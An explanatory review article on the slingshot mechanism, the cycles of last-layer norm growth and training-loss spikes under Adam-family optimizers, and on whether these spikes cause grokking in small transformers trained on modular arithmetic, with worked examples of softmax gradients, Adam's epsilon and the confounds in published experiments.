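# The slingshot mechanism: loss spikes under Adam and their role in grokking

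## Grokking, Adam and cross-entropy: the background

The slingshot mechanism is a repeating pattern late in neural network training, in which the weights of the last layer grow, the training loss spikes and the growth stops. It attracts interest mostly because of its link with grokking, a sudden rise in test accuracy long after the network fits its training data perfectly. The argument over that link depends mainly on how the loss scores a network's answers and how the optimizer turns that score into changes to the weights.

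### A network that learned to divide

Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI first reported grokking in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to fill in tables of arithmetic. Their main example was division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 uses only the numbers 0 to 96, and counting wraps round to 0 after 96. Dividing 5 by 3 means finding the number that gives 5 when multiplied by 3. The answer is 34, because 3 × 34 = 102, which wraps round to 5. The table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, since division by zero has no answer. Power and colleagues trained the network on a random half of the entries and tested it on the other half. They gave it each number as a bare symbol, with no digits and no order, so it could learn how the numbers were related only from the equations.

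The network had two layers and about 400,000 weights (the numbers that training adjusts), not counting those that encode the symbols. Within 1,000 steps (small adjustments of all the weights), it got almost all of the training half right but still did no better than chance on the test half. It showed very little sign of generalizing before step 100,000 and reached near-perfect accuracy on the test half only close to step 1,000,000.

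This was odd because a network of that size can easily memorize 4,656 answers, and little normally changes after it does. Practitioners were used to small gains in test accuracy after the test loss stopped falling, not to a climb from chance to perfect accuracy. The test loss also rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell again. A rising test loss is the textbook sign of overfitting, and anyone who followed the usual advice to stop there would have been left with a network that had only memorized its training data.

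The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. For another table, the composition of permutations of five objects, generalization required a training set with roughly a quarter of the entries or more. Near that limit, removing 1% of the training data lengthened the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%, while the time to memorize stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rise more or less together.

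The division run used no weight decay, unlike most of the experiments in *Grokking*. Weight decay steadily pulls all weights towards zero during training, and it more than halved the data a network needed compared with most other interventions.

### Softmax, cross-entropy and gradients that sum to zero

For each question the network outputs a raw score for every possible answer. These scores are its logits. The softmax function turns logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities q₁, q₂, …:

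qₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponentials make every score positive, and dividing by their total makes the results add up to 1. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct answer:

L = −log q(correct) = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − z(correct)

Training works from the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each quantity the loss depends on. Gradient descent, the simplest training rule, moves every weight a little way down its slope. For the logits the slope comes straight out of the second form of the loss. Differentiating the log-sum term with respect to zₖ gives exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is just qₖ. The last term contributes −1 for the correct answer and nothing for the others. So

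∂L/∂zₖ = qₖ − yₖ

where yₖ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other: predicted probability minus target.

Suppose there are three possible answers with logits 2, 1 and 0, and the first is correct. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which total 11.107, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The gradients are −0.335, +0.245 and +0.090. They sum to zero, as they do for any logits, because the probabilities and the targets each sum to 1.

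The same property holds for the weights of the last layer. That layer computes each logit as zₖ = wₖ · h, where h is the feature vector (the list of numbers that the earlier layers produce from the question) and wₖ is the row of weights for answer k. The gradient on row k is (qₖ − yₖ)h, so the gradients on the rows also sum to zero. As *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out, plain gradient descent therefore leaves the average row unchanged. This is true in exact arithmetic, but rounding can shift the average.

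### Why the weights keep growing

The three-answer network above already answers its question correctly, but its loss is still 0.408. Multiplying every logit by the same number greater than 1 would lower the loss without changing the answer.

| Logits | Probability of correct answer | Loss | Gradient on correct logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | 0.408 | −0.335 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.867 | 0.143 | −0.133 |
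| 10, 5, 0 | 0.9933 | 0.0068 | −0.0067 |
| 20, 10, 0 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | −0.000045 |

The network gives the same answer in every row, but its confidence changes. Doubling the last-layer weights is enough to double the logits, because the logits are proportional to those weights. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, call this scaling naïve loss minimization. They compared the direction of the updates with the scaling direction in networks that had already reached 100% training accuracy. For output layers, they found a cosine similarity as high as 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. A large part of late training therefore makes the network more confident in answers it already gets right.

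Cross-entropy loss keeps falling toward zero as the weights grow, but no finite weights bring it to zero. Squared-error loss, by contrast, rises again when a logit overshoots its target value.

How fast the weights grow is another matter, and the last column of the table shows the brake. The gradient on the correct logit is minus the residual probability r, the total probability still given to wrong answers. It falls roughly as exp(−Δ), where the logit margin Δ is how far the correct answer's logit exceeds the others. So the push towards larger weights dies away exponentially as the weights grow. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what follows for linear classifiers on separable data, meaning data that some linear classifier gets entirely right. After t steps of gradient descent the weights are

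w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is a fixed vector pointing in the direction that separates the classes with the widest margin, and ρ(t) is a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets. The logarithm appears because a quantity that grows at a rate of exp(−its own size) grows like log t, so each unit of growth takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before. A multiclass version of the theorem covers softmax and cross-entropy.

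Real networks roughly follow this pattern too. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier with stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from small batches of data, and tracked the Euclidean norm of the last layer's weights. The norm was 13.6 after 50 passes through the data and 27.5 after 4,000, so it about doubled with eighty times as much training. Over the same period, the error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, even though the loss on them more than doubled.

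Grokking appears too fast to be an extreme case of this slow late improvement. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate by Lyu and colleagues that grokking under cross-entropy without weight decay would take gradient descent about 10^100 steps, whereas the division run took a million. They add that norms in unregularized networks often grow much faster than logarithmically. However, the division run used Adam rather than gradient descent.

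### What Adam does with a tiny gradient

Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, is an adaptive optimizer: it divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its size. For a weight θ whose gradient at step t is gₜ, it keeps two running averages, both starting at zero:

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

The first moment m tracks the gradient and the second moment v tracks its square. The decay rates β₁ and β₂ set how long each average remembers. Because both start at zero, their early values are too small, and Adam corrects for that:

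m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ),  v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

Then it takes the step

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant that keeps the denominator away from zero. The usual settings are η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10^-8. With these, m averages over roughly the last ten gradients and v over roughly the last thousand. (Most of the experiments in *Grokking* set β₂ to 0.98, which shortens the second figure to about fifty.)

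Now suppose some weight has a gradient of one millionth, 10^-6, at the first step and at every step after it. At the first step m = 0.1 × 10^-6 = 10^-7 and v = 0.001 × 10^-12 = 10^-15. The corrections divide these by 0.1 and 0.001, which gives m̂ = 10^-6 and √v̂ = 10^-6. The step is

0.001 × 10^-6 / (10^-6 + 10^-8) ≈ 0.00099

With the same learning rate, plain gradient descent would have moved the weight by 10^-9, about a million times less. If the gradient had been 1 instead of a millionth, Adam's step would have been 0.001, only slightly longer. If the gradient stays constant, later steps are the same size, because the corrected averages equal g and g² exactly.

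If all gradients are multiplied by the same factor, the factor cancels between the numerator and denominator of Adam's update, so a learning rate that works well keeps working whatever the scale of the loss. Kingma and Ba present this as an advantage, and for most purposes it is. After memorization, though, it means the weights can keep moving at nearly full speed even when the residual probability, and the gradients with it, have shrunk a thousandfold, provided the gradients keep a steady direction.

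Under Adam, smaller gradients lead to smaller steps only when the gradients get down to about the size of ε. With ε = 10^-8, a steady gradient of 10^-8 gives half a full step, and one of 10^-10 gives about a hundredth. In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) describe the same two regimes, with a normalized step that stays close to 1 while the gradient is far above ε and shrinks in proportion to the gradient once it is far below.

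Normalization also stops the zero-sum property from carrying over from the gradients to Adam's steps. If the three gradients of the earlier example (−0.335, +0.245 and +0.090) belonged to three weights, Adam's first step would move all three by almost the same distance, one up and two down, so the steps would not sum to zero.

Theorists have since worked out how this affects norm growth, at least for linear classifiers. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, set ε to zero and showed that Adam approaches a different solution from gradient descent, one that maximizes the margin relative to the largest single weight instead of the Euclidean length. For a broad class of shrinking learning rates, Adam gets close to its solution in polynomial time, whereas gradient descent needs exponential time. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable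 Linear Classification*, included ε and found that Adam takes nearly full-sized steps until the norm reaches the order of log(1/ε), then settles into the slow, logarithmic growth of gradient descent. For the default ε, that logarithm is about 18, not counting a constant that depends on the data. These results make fast norm growth after memorization unsurprising under Adam, but they don't explain a loss spike, because the training loss goes to zero in both analyses.

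### Weight decay as a separate pull

The obvious remedy for growing weights is to shrink them. The traditional method, L2 regularization, adds a penalty on the squared weights to the loss, so that a term proportional to θ joins the gradient. Under plain gradient descent this amounts to shaving a fixed fraction off every weight at every step. Under Adam it does not, as Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed. The penalty's gradient goes through the same division as everything else, and weights with large gradients end up with a weaker pull. Their variant, AdamW, takes the decay out of the adaptive step:

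θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η ( m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε) + λθₜ₋₁ )

Barron and colleagues use this form, which multiplies λ by the learning rate; Loshchilov and Hutter's original did not. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the decay term removes 0.1% of each weight per step. Under a steady gradient, the first term in the bracket never exceeds 1, so decay stops a weight from growing beyond 1/λ, while λ = 0 sets no limit.

Prieto and colleagues argue that weight decay is the most reliable way to produce grokking because it shrinks the weights along the direction in which naïve loss minimization inflates them. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) consistently found grokking in small transformers that learned addition modulo 113 with λ = 1, but none without regularization. They also identified the circuit in the trained networks, a set of weights that adds numbers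 by turning them into rotations.

But the division run grokked without weight decay. Thilak, Littwin and colleagues at Apple returned to that set-up in *The Slingshot Mechanism* (2022) and reported that, without explicit regularization, grokking happens almost exclusively at the onset of slingshots. Do these late loss spikes cause grokking, or do they only tend to occur at the same time? If they cause it, how does that fit with the circuits that networks are found to learn?

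## The cycle: norm growth, loss spike, plateau

The claim that loss spikes and grokking occur together began when Thilak and colleagues repeated the division experiment. Besides loss and accuracy, they logged the last-layer norm and how far the network's features moved at each step. These two measurements showed a regular pattern during a long stretch of training in which accuracy on the held-out equations hardly changed.

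### One cycle in the division run

The network was a transformer with two layers of width 128, four attention heads per layer and about 450,000 weights. It trained with Adam on batches of 512 equations, with a learning rate of 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.98, ε = 10^-8 and no weight decay. Training accuracy was high by about step 300. Validation accuracy, the share of held-out equations the network gets right, started to rise only after about step 100,000.

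To track the features, Thilak and colleagues computed a relative change for each layer:

‖hₜ₊₁ − hₜ‖ / ‖hₜ‖

Here hₜ is the layer's output after step t, and the double bars mean Euclidean length. A value of 0.01 means one step moved the features by 1% of their length.

Once the network has fitted the training equations, the norm of its last layer begins to alternate between fast growth and plateaus. During the growth phase, training loss stays close to zero, training accuracy stays perfect, and the features of both layers barely change. So the network is mostly scaling up outputs that are already correct, as expected with cross-entropy loss and Adam.

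Then the growth stops abruptly. The network starts to get training equations wrong again, the training loss spikes, and the features of both layers change quickly. In their own runs of the same kind, Liu and colleagues found that the loss jumps from practically zero back to about the level of random guessing, which is log 97, or about 4.6, for 97 possible answers.

In the plateau that follows, the norm stays roughly level while the training loss fluctuates wildly and the features keep changing. Liu and colleagues found that the weights keep most of their size after a spike, but the logits quickly shrink to where they were before the run-up, so the network loses its extreme confidence. Eventually the loss settles, the norm starts to grow again and a new cycle begins. Thilak and colleagues define one slingshot as the period from the start of the growth to the end of the plateau, and a run typically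 contains several.

The feature curves are the most suggestive evidence here. If the features stay fixed while the norm grows and move when the loss spikes, then the network probably does its late learning around the spikes. But relative change measures only how far the features move, so a network that scrambles its features could produce the same curve as one that improves them.

A second measurement has a similar weakness. Thilak and colleagues measured how far the weights turned from their initial direction during training, separately for the last layer and for all the earlier layers. The last layer turned faster. The earlier layers turned further in runs with slingshots than in runs without, on addition, multiplication and division. However, the runs without slingshots used a larger ε, which shortens Adam's steps when gradients are small, and that alone might explain why their earlier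 layers turned less.

### How strict is the pattern?

Thilak and colleagues gave no mathematical definition of a slingshot. They wrote that they had removed all attempts at one because they lacked a satisfactory theory, so they identified cycles from the curves. This matters because the curves vary from case to case.

The plateau is the least consistent part of the cycle. Liu and colleagues saw the last-layer norm climb in distinct steps when they applied layer normalization, which rescales each example's features to a standard size, just before the last layer. In fully connected networks without it, the norm grew continuously, even though the loss still spiked. However, Thilak and colleagues' first example of the full cycle, including plateaus, is a fully connected network, and they don't mention using layer normalization there. In one of their convolutional networks, the norm sometimes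 fell.

The loss spike is the more dependable sign, and Liu and colleagues used it to identify which networks showed the effect. Their list can therefore include networks that never showed a clean plateau, so it is not quite equivalent to the earlier group's list.

### Networks and data

Thilak and colleagues found cycles well beyond modular division. They ran 18 further arithmetic datasets, covering operations such as addition, subtraction and a³ + b with different shares of the table held out, and saw slingshots in all 18. They also trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and on artificial data. Cycles appeared in every set-up in this table:

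| Network | Training data | Batch size |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, 12 layers, 10 million weights | 1,000 CIFAR-10 images | 128 |
| Larger vision transformer, 12 layers | All 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images | 512 |
| VGG11-type convolutional network, with and without batch normalization | 200 CIFAR-10 images | All 200 |
| Fully connected network, 6 layers | 200 CIFAR-10 images | All 200 |
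| Linear network, 6 layers | 200 CIFAR-10 images | All 200 |
| Fully connected network, 4 layers | Synthetic points in 8 classes | 128 |

The linear network is the most informative of these. Its six layers have no nonlinear step between them, so they multiply out to a single matrix, and the network can represent only a linear classifier. It still went through several cycles, so slingshots do not require attention or any other machinery that a transformer might use to work out modular arithmetic.

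The cycles also occur when a network has almost no chance of generalizing, whatever the spikes do for generalization on arithmetic. Thilak and colleagues used only 200 or 1,000 images so that the networks would fit the data quickly and go through many cycles (the smaller vision transformer went through five clear ones). They expected no generalization from so few images and looked only at the training curves.

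Each point in the synthetic data had 128 coordinates, but only three carried information about its class, and the other 125 were random numbers. When Thilak and colleagues used low-dimensional data instead, they saw no slingshots. They did not explain why, but extra random coordinates make it easier for a network to separate every training point from the others, and so to become very confident about all of them.

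Liu and colleagues later retested most of these networks and added ResNet18, a convolutional network with shortcut connections between its layers. They trained with Adam for 10,000 passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, they used five random seeds each for a fully connected network, a vision transformer, and VGG11 with and without batch normalization. All 20 of these runs had loss spikes, but ResNet18 had none. Its residual probability kept falling quickly, while that of the fully connected network, VGG11 and the vision transformer levelled off before a spike. This difference may help explain what causes the spikes.

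Depth seems to help produce slingshots, but it isn't essential. Liu and colleagues note that Nanda and colleagues had difficulty getting slingshots in shallow networks. But *the slingshot helps with learning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes them in networks with a single hidden layer. The task was sparse parity, in which the answer depends only on whether the number of 1s among a few chosen bits is odd or even.

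The same post reports slingshots under hinge loss as well as cross-entropy. Hinge loss does not use a softmax. It penalizes an answer only until its margin reaches a set value, after which the loss and its gradient are exactly zero. An explanation based only on the softmax calculation therefore cannot account for the slingshots seen with hinge loss.

### Optimizers

The cycles depend more on the optimizer than on the network. Thilak and colleagues saw them with Adam, AdamW and RMSProp. Like Adam, RMSProp scales updates using a running average of squared gradients, but their RMSProp runs used no momentum. They saw no cycles with Adagrad or with stochastic gradient descent, whether or not it used momentum.

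On modular division, the transformer trained with gradient descent and momentum 0.9 for 1.5 million steps, three times as long as with Adam, at learning rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. It showed no slingshot and did not generalize. The six-layer linear network on CIFAR-10 also cycled under AdamW and RMSProp but not under gradient descent.

Still, this does not show that a slingshot needs an adaptive optimizer, because gradient descent slows down so much after memorization that it may never reach the region where spikes occur. To overcome this slowdown, Liu and colleagues switched a run from Adam to gradient descent once the loss had reached zero and set the learning rate to 100,000. The loss spiked at about the same point as under Adam, but the run then diverged and never recovered. So very large steps may be enough to cause a spike, while the recovery that makes it a cycle depends on Adam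 shortening its steps again.

Adagrad is also adaptive, but it does not produce the cycles. It divides each gradient by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients. That sum can never shrink, so large gradients from early training keep the steps small for the rest of the run. In Adam and RMSProp, old gradients fade from the average, so the denominator can fall along with the gradient. The results fit the rule that cycles appear under optimizers that can restore long steps after the gradients have become small.

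One might then suspect the memory itself. If the denominator reflects a long quiet period when a larger gradient arrives, Adam will overshoot. But Thilak and colleagues also set both β₁ and β₂ to zero on the synthetic data, which removes the memory altogether. The first moment is then just the current gradient g and the second moment is g², so the step becomes

η g / (|g| + ε)

This step can never exceed the learning rate, and slingshots occurred anyway, so a stale denominator can't be necessary for spikes, though it may make them worse. The step can still change abruptly. If many gradients rise together from far below ε to well above it, the parameters suddenly go from barely moving to moving by almost the full learning rate at each step.

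Slingshots were fairly robust to other values of β₁ and β₂, though some combinations produced none. Training diverged with β₂ = 0 and β₁ above 0.2, which is unsurprising because Adam then divides an average that includes old gradients by the size of the current gradient, which may be far smaller.

### From the 2022 preprint to the 2024 article

Thilak and colleagues first presented the work in 2022 at "Has it Trained Yet?", a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Two years later, the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published a version under a new title, *The Slingshot Effect* (Thilak, Littwin and colleagues, 2024). The two abstracts describe the same cycle but treat grokking differently.

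The 2022 preprint had "the Grokking Phenomenon" in its title, and its abstract opened with an attempt to explain grokking. The title of the 2024 journal article mentions only a late-stage anomaly in optimization, and grokking appears near the end of the abstract as a noteworthy observation. The article also weakened the claim that grokking without explicit regularization happens "almost exclusively" at the onset of slingshots, changing the wording to "predominantly". It dropped "useful" from the preprint's description of the effect as a "surprising and useful" bias of adaptive optimizers.

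The 2022 and 2024 abstracts by Thilak and colleagues both state that grokking is absent without slingshots. The 2022 abstract limits this claim to training without explicit regularization. The 2024 abstract adds that it holds "even in the absence of explicit regularization", which, read literally, covers regularized training as well. The narrower 2022 claim is the one worth testing, because the broader one would be too strong. Nanda and colleagues got grokking with weight decay while computing the loss in 64-bit arithmetic, which Liu and colleagues found removes the spikes.

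The article's subtitle also differs slightly between sources. The journal uses "Adaptive Gradient Methods", whereas Thilak and colleagues' listing on Apple's research site uses "Adam-Family of Optimization Methods". The second fits their evidence better, since Adagrad is an adaptive method and showed no cycles.

Neither version offers a settled explanation. The preprint suggests that the norm grows until the loss surface becomes so curved that the next steps fling the weights elsewhere, hence the name "slingshot", but it leaves open what stops the growth. The 2024 abstract still says that no known theory of optimization explains the effect.

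### Why ordinary training rarely shows it

Slingshots are easy to reproduce, yet nobody had described them before 2022. This is partly because the cycles start after a network has fitted its training data perfectly, often long after, and most practitioners stop training well before the 10,000 passes that Liu and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.

Liu and colleagues trained on 200, 2,000, 20,000 and all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, using all the selected images in every step, and found clear spikes at each size. They argue that small batches and weight decay, both common in ordinary training, prevent the cycles.

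Small batches make the gradient noisy, so each batch pushes the weights in a slightly different direction. This slows the approach to the near-zero loss at which spikes start. The noise also makes it unlikely that all examples reach that point together. When Liu and colleagues trained VGG11 on batches of 256, about half the images had a computed loss of exactly zero after a million steps. The other half still supplied gradients, which kept Adam's running averages from decaying toward zero. No spike followed, although the logits continued to grow rapidly.

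Language models are even further from the conditions for a cycle. Liu and colleagues trained one with 110 million weights on web text for 100,000 steps. Each step included roughly 131,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. About 4,000 of them (3%) had a computed loss of exactly zero, and many of these belonged to fixed phrases such as "example.org". Most text is less predictable, so the other tokens keep producing gradients.

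Batch noise can't be the whole explanation. Thilak and colleagues trained their larger vision transformer on all of CIFAR-10 in batches of 512, which means 98 different batches per pass, and it still went through multiple slingshots. Its learning rate of 0.0001 may have contributed, since it was a tenth of the rate in most of these experiments, and Liu and colleagues found that smaller learning rates made spikes more likely. In a wider set of runs on 10,000 to 50,000 images, Thilak and colleagues found that some networks never had a slingshot. Noise seems to make cycles rarer and harder to predict, but it doesn't always prevent them.

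AdamW's limit on individual weights bounds the logits only loosely, which weakens the case for weight decay. Liu and colleagues reason that limiting each weight to about 1/λ also bounds the logits, so the logit margin should rarely exceed about 16, where they locate the start of the problem in 32-bit arithmetic. But each logit adds up many products of weights and features, so a network whose weights all stay below 1 can still have a margin well above 16.

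As Thilak and colleagues raised weight decay from 0 to 1 on modular division, the slingshots disappeared and the network generalized quickly. They describe this training as stable in the main text of their preprint, but in the appendix they report that the loss remained unstable and conclude that weight decay does not reduce instability.

Barron and colleagues found a clearer exception. They trained networks on addition modulo 31 with λ = 1 and the default ε of 10^-8, and the margin repeatedly climbed to about 16.6, dropped and rebounded. Their explanation is a balance between weight decay and Adam's push, which fades only once the gradients, shrinking like exp(−Δ), fall below about ε. Growth should therefore stop when the margin Δ is near

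log(1/ε) = log(10^8) ≈ 18.4

That balance point is slightly too high, because spikes start when the margin reaches 16.6. With ε = 10^-7, the balance lies at about 16.1, and the same training run settles without spiking. Weaker decay would not help, since the margin would rise further before the forces balanced. Whether weight decay prevents slingshots can therefore depend on ε, which most people leave at its default.

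## The evidence that grokking follows the spikes

Thilak and colleagues make two claims about networks trained without explicit regularization: that grokking nearly always comes at the "onset" of a slingshot, and that networks with no slingshots do not grok. The first claim is about timing within a run. The second compares runs with and without slingshots, and it matters more for deciding whether slingshots cause grokking.

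The word "onset" is slightly misleading, because the claim makes sense only if it means the loss spike. Thilak and colleagues define a slingshot as starting when the norm begins to grow, but the jumps in accuracy they describe come at the switch from growth to plateau, when the loss spikes.

The restriction to training without regularization also excludes much of the grokking known at the time. Power and colleagues dropped weight decay for the division run only because they wanted to emphasize how late generalization can begin.

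### Timing within a run

On modular division, Liu and colleagues saw test accuracy rise at each spike until it reached 100% after 500,000 training steps. A single late rise after a spike would prove little, because in a run with many cycles some spike comes shortly before almost any event, but a rise at every spike is harder to attribute to chance. Even so, something that builds up beforehand could cause both the spike and the rise.

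*Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) reports that in networks trained on the same kind of arithmetic, the weights changed direction abruptly at slingshots and very little in between. The paper also plots the loss along a straight line from the current weights to the final ones. Two points on that line had low training loss. The memorizing network was at one of them, and only the other had low validation loss. A spike could therefore move the network out of the memorizing solution.

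However, a straight line through a space with so many dimensions may cross a barrier that the network could go around. The paper recommends caution with these plots and leaves open whether the rough loss surface causes the late generalization. It also reports that the disturbances continue after the network has generalized, which means many spikes occur too late to cause grokking.

### The ε sweep

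The main evidence for the second claim comes from an experiment in which Thilak and colleagues kept the division set-up and changed only Adam's ε. They designed it to test whether a large enough ε would stop the spikes. When the training loss is close to zero, the gradients are tiny, so ε starts to affect the size of Adam's steps.

Smaller values of ε gave more slingshot cycles and earlier grokking. Every network that grokked also had slingshots. At the largest value, 10^-5, neither slingshots nor grokking appeared in 500,000 steps. Liu and colleagues later confirmed the effect on the spikes, which became rarer at ε = 10^-6 and disappeared at 10^-5.

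This looks like a dose-response relationship, in which more spikes bring earlier generalization. But ε changes more than the spikes. Under a steady gradient g, a weight takes g / (g + ε) of a full step:

| Steady gradient | ε = 10^-8 | ε = 10^-7 | ε = 10^-6 | ε = 10^-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-5 | 99.9% | 99% | 91% | 50% |
| 10^-6 | 99% | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 10^-7 | 91% | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 10^-8 | 50% | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |

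ε makes almost no difference early in training, when the gradients are far larger than any of these values, but it matters a great deal after memorization. Liu and colleagues measured an average gradient of about 3 × 10^-9 shortly before a spike. With a gradient of that size, Adam takes 23% of a full step if ε = 10^-8 and 0.03% if ε = 10^-5. If the gradient stayed that small, 500,000 steps at the larger ε would cover the same distance as about 650 steps at the smaller one.

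The run that never grokked may have failed because it had no spikes, or because its weights hardly moved after it had memorized the training data. The ε sweep is consistent with both explanations.

This effect of ε also occurs outside slingshots. Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* that ε needs tuning like any other setting.

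The figure of 650 steps is too pessimistic, though, because a network that moves more slowly also keeps its larger gradients for longer. *Replaying the Same Gradients at a Different ε* (Kyo, 2026) measured this kind of error in a small language model. Kyo raised ε from 10^-8 to 10^-4 and predicted how far the output weights for one rare word would move by dividing the gradients from the low-ε run by the larger constant. In the actual high-ε runs, the weights moved 5.0 to 7.7 times as far as predicted under ordinary softmax cross-entropy, and 8.9 to 11.4 times as far under another loss. These results cover one word in one model, so they give only a rough idea of the correction. But even a tenfold correction would leave the division run at ε = 10^-5 moving dozens of times more slowly than the run at 10^-8.

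Raising the learning rate from the start of training to compensate for a larger ε would almost certainly ruin the run. When the gradient g is far below ε, the step is roughly (η/ε) × g. With a learning rate η of 0.001, the multiplier η/ε is 100,000 at ε = 10^-8 and only 100 at ε = 10^-5. Restoring it to 100,000 would take a learning rate of 1, a thousandfold increase, and Power and colleagues found that networks generalized only over a range of learning rates spanning about one order of magnitude.

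The same ratio, η/ε, limits how strongly Adam can react when a gradient reappears after a period near zero, which is why, according to Liu and colleagues, a larger ε stops the spikes. Restoring the late steps would therefore probably bring back the spikes. A clean test has to remove the spikes without changing ε. Later experiments do this by computing the loss more accurately, and Barron and colleagues found that spike-free networks could still generalize, even without weight decay.

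The same confound affects the finding that earlier layers turn further from their initial direction in runs with slingshots. Thilak and colleagues suggest that this movement eventually helps the network generalize, but their runs with slingshots used ε values of 10^-8 and 10^-7, while those without used 10^-5 and 10^-4.

### More operations, and cycles without grokking

Thilak and colleagues repeated the ε sweep on several arithmetic operations, training on different shares of each table using AdamW without weight decay. Some runs had both slingshots and grokking, some had only slingshots, and some had neither, but none grokked without slingshots.

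That last result extends the division finding to other tables, but it has the same weakness. The slingshots disappeared at the higher values of ε, so the runs without slingshots were again the ones that took shorter steps late in training.

The runs with slingshots but no grokking show that spikes are not enough, even in the kind of network and data where grokking is common. A network also needs enough examples and a pattern that it can find. Power and colleagues never got a network to generalize on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 within their training budget, even when they trained it on 95% of the table. They described the data as effectively random to such a network. Spikes would probably not help in that case, however many there were.

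The 18 further datasets, all of which produced slingshots, also all produced generalization. This sounds like 18 separate confirmations, but the datasets cover only seven operations:

| Operation (modulo 97) | Share of the table used for training |
|---|---|
| a + b | 50%, 60%, 70% |
| a − b | 60%, 70%, 80% |
| a × b | 50%, 60% |
| a ÷ b | 50%, 60%, 70% |
| a² + b | 70%, 80% |
| a³ + b | 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% |
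| a + b if a is even, otherwise a − b | 70% |

One of them, division with half the table, is the original example. More importantly, all 18 had both slingshots and generalization, so there is no spike-free run for comparison.

On half of the datasets, the networks also trained on 70% or 80% of the table. With that much data, training and test accuracy often rise roughly together. Some of these networks may have generalized before their first spike, in which case the spike couldn't have caused it. The 18 datasets are good evidence that slingshots are common in this kind of training, but only weak evidence that they cause generalization.

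### Why gradient descent is a poor control

The comparison with gradient descent seems to avoid the problem with ε, since gradient descent has no ε. When Thilak and colleagues used it to train the division network for 1.5 million steps, the network had no slingshots and did not generalize.

However, gradient descent, like Adam with a large ε, can't take the long steps that Adam normally takes after memorization. Given the estimate of 10^100 steps, we shouldn't expect it to grok in 1.5 million. The experiment shows that Adam can generalize on this task faster than gradient descent can, but not whether this advantage comes from the spikes or from Adam's speed between them.

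### Photographs and synthetic data

Thilak and colleagues trained a 12-layer vision transformer on 10,000, 20,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, with several learning rates for each size. For every run, they noted whether the highest test accuracy came before or after the first slingshot began. It usually came after, but in some runs it came before, and other runs had no slingshot.

This evidence is weaker than it may seem. A result counts as "post-slingshot" if it comes at any time after the first slingshot starts, even many thousands of steps later. If the first slingshot starts halfway through a run, half of all checkpoints are post-slingshot by definition. Test accuracy can also improve late for other reasons. The test accuracy of Soudry and colleagues' image classifier improved late under stochastic gradient descent, which produced no slingshots in any of Thilak and colleagues'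 experiments. A fair test would compare the gain in test accuracy across a spike with the gain over an equally long stretch without one.

In the runs on the full training set, test accuracy peaked in the passes after a slingshot, and the overall maximum came very late. But these runs show only some improvement in an ordinary image classifier, which is much weaker than the jump from chance to perfect accuracy seen in grokking.

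There is no single value of ε above which the spikes stop, and a smaller ε does not always help a network generalize. On division, smaller values were better, and 10^-5 prevented both slingshots and grokking. On the synthetic points, the network with the highest validation accuracy used ε = 10^-5 and did have slingshots.

When Thilak and colleagues varied β₁ and β₂ instead, some combinations removed the slingshots, and the higher validation accuracies came from networks that still had them. In one respect this is a better test than the ε sweep, because it changes the spikes without changing the limit that ε puts on late steps. But it also changes how Adam averages gradients throughout training, which could affect accuracy by itself. The task was also a small artificial classification problem, so the result can't settle what happens in modular arithmetic.

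### Generalizing without the cycles

Thilak and colleagues themselves report some of the best evidence against a special role for spikes. In their division experiments, weight decay removed both the slingshots and the long delay before generalization. Addition and multiplication gave similar results.

This shows that a network can find the general solution sooner and without the cycles. Strictly speaking, it does not contradict their claim, because weight decay is explicit regularization, which the claim excludes, and a network that generalizes without a long delay has not grokked.

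Their other experiment comes closer to a counterexample. They rescaled each row of last-layer weights and each feature vector to length 1, and computed the logits as

z = (w · f) / τ

where w is a normalized weight row, f is the normalized feature vector and τ is a constant called the temperature. They tried temperatures of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Low temperatures let the network fit the data better but made training unstable, and 0.25 gave the best compromise. On division, the network at that temperature fitted its training data without visible instability, and its validation accuracy rose late in training. Thilak and colleagues call this grokking. On multiplication the same temperature gave almost perfect validation accuracy.

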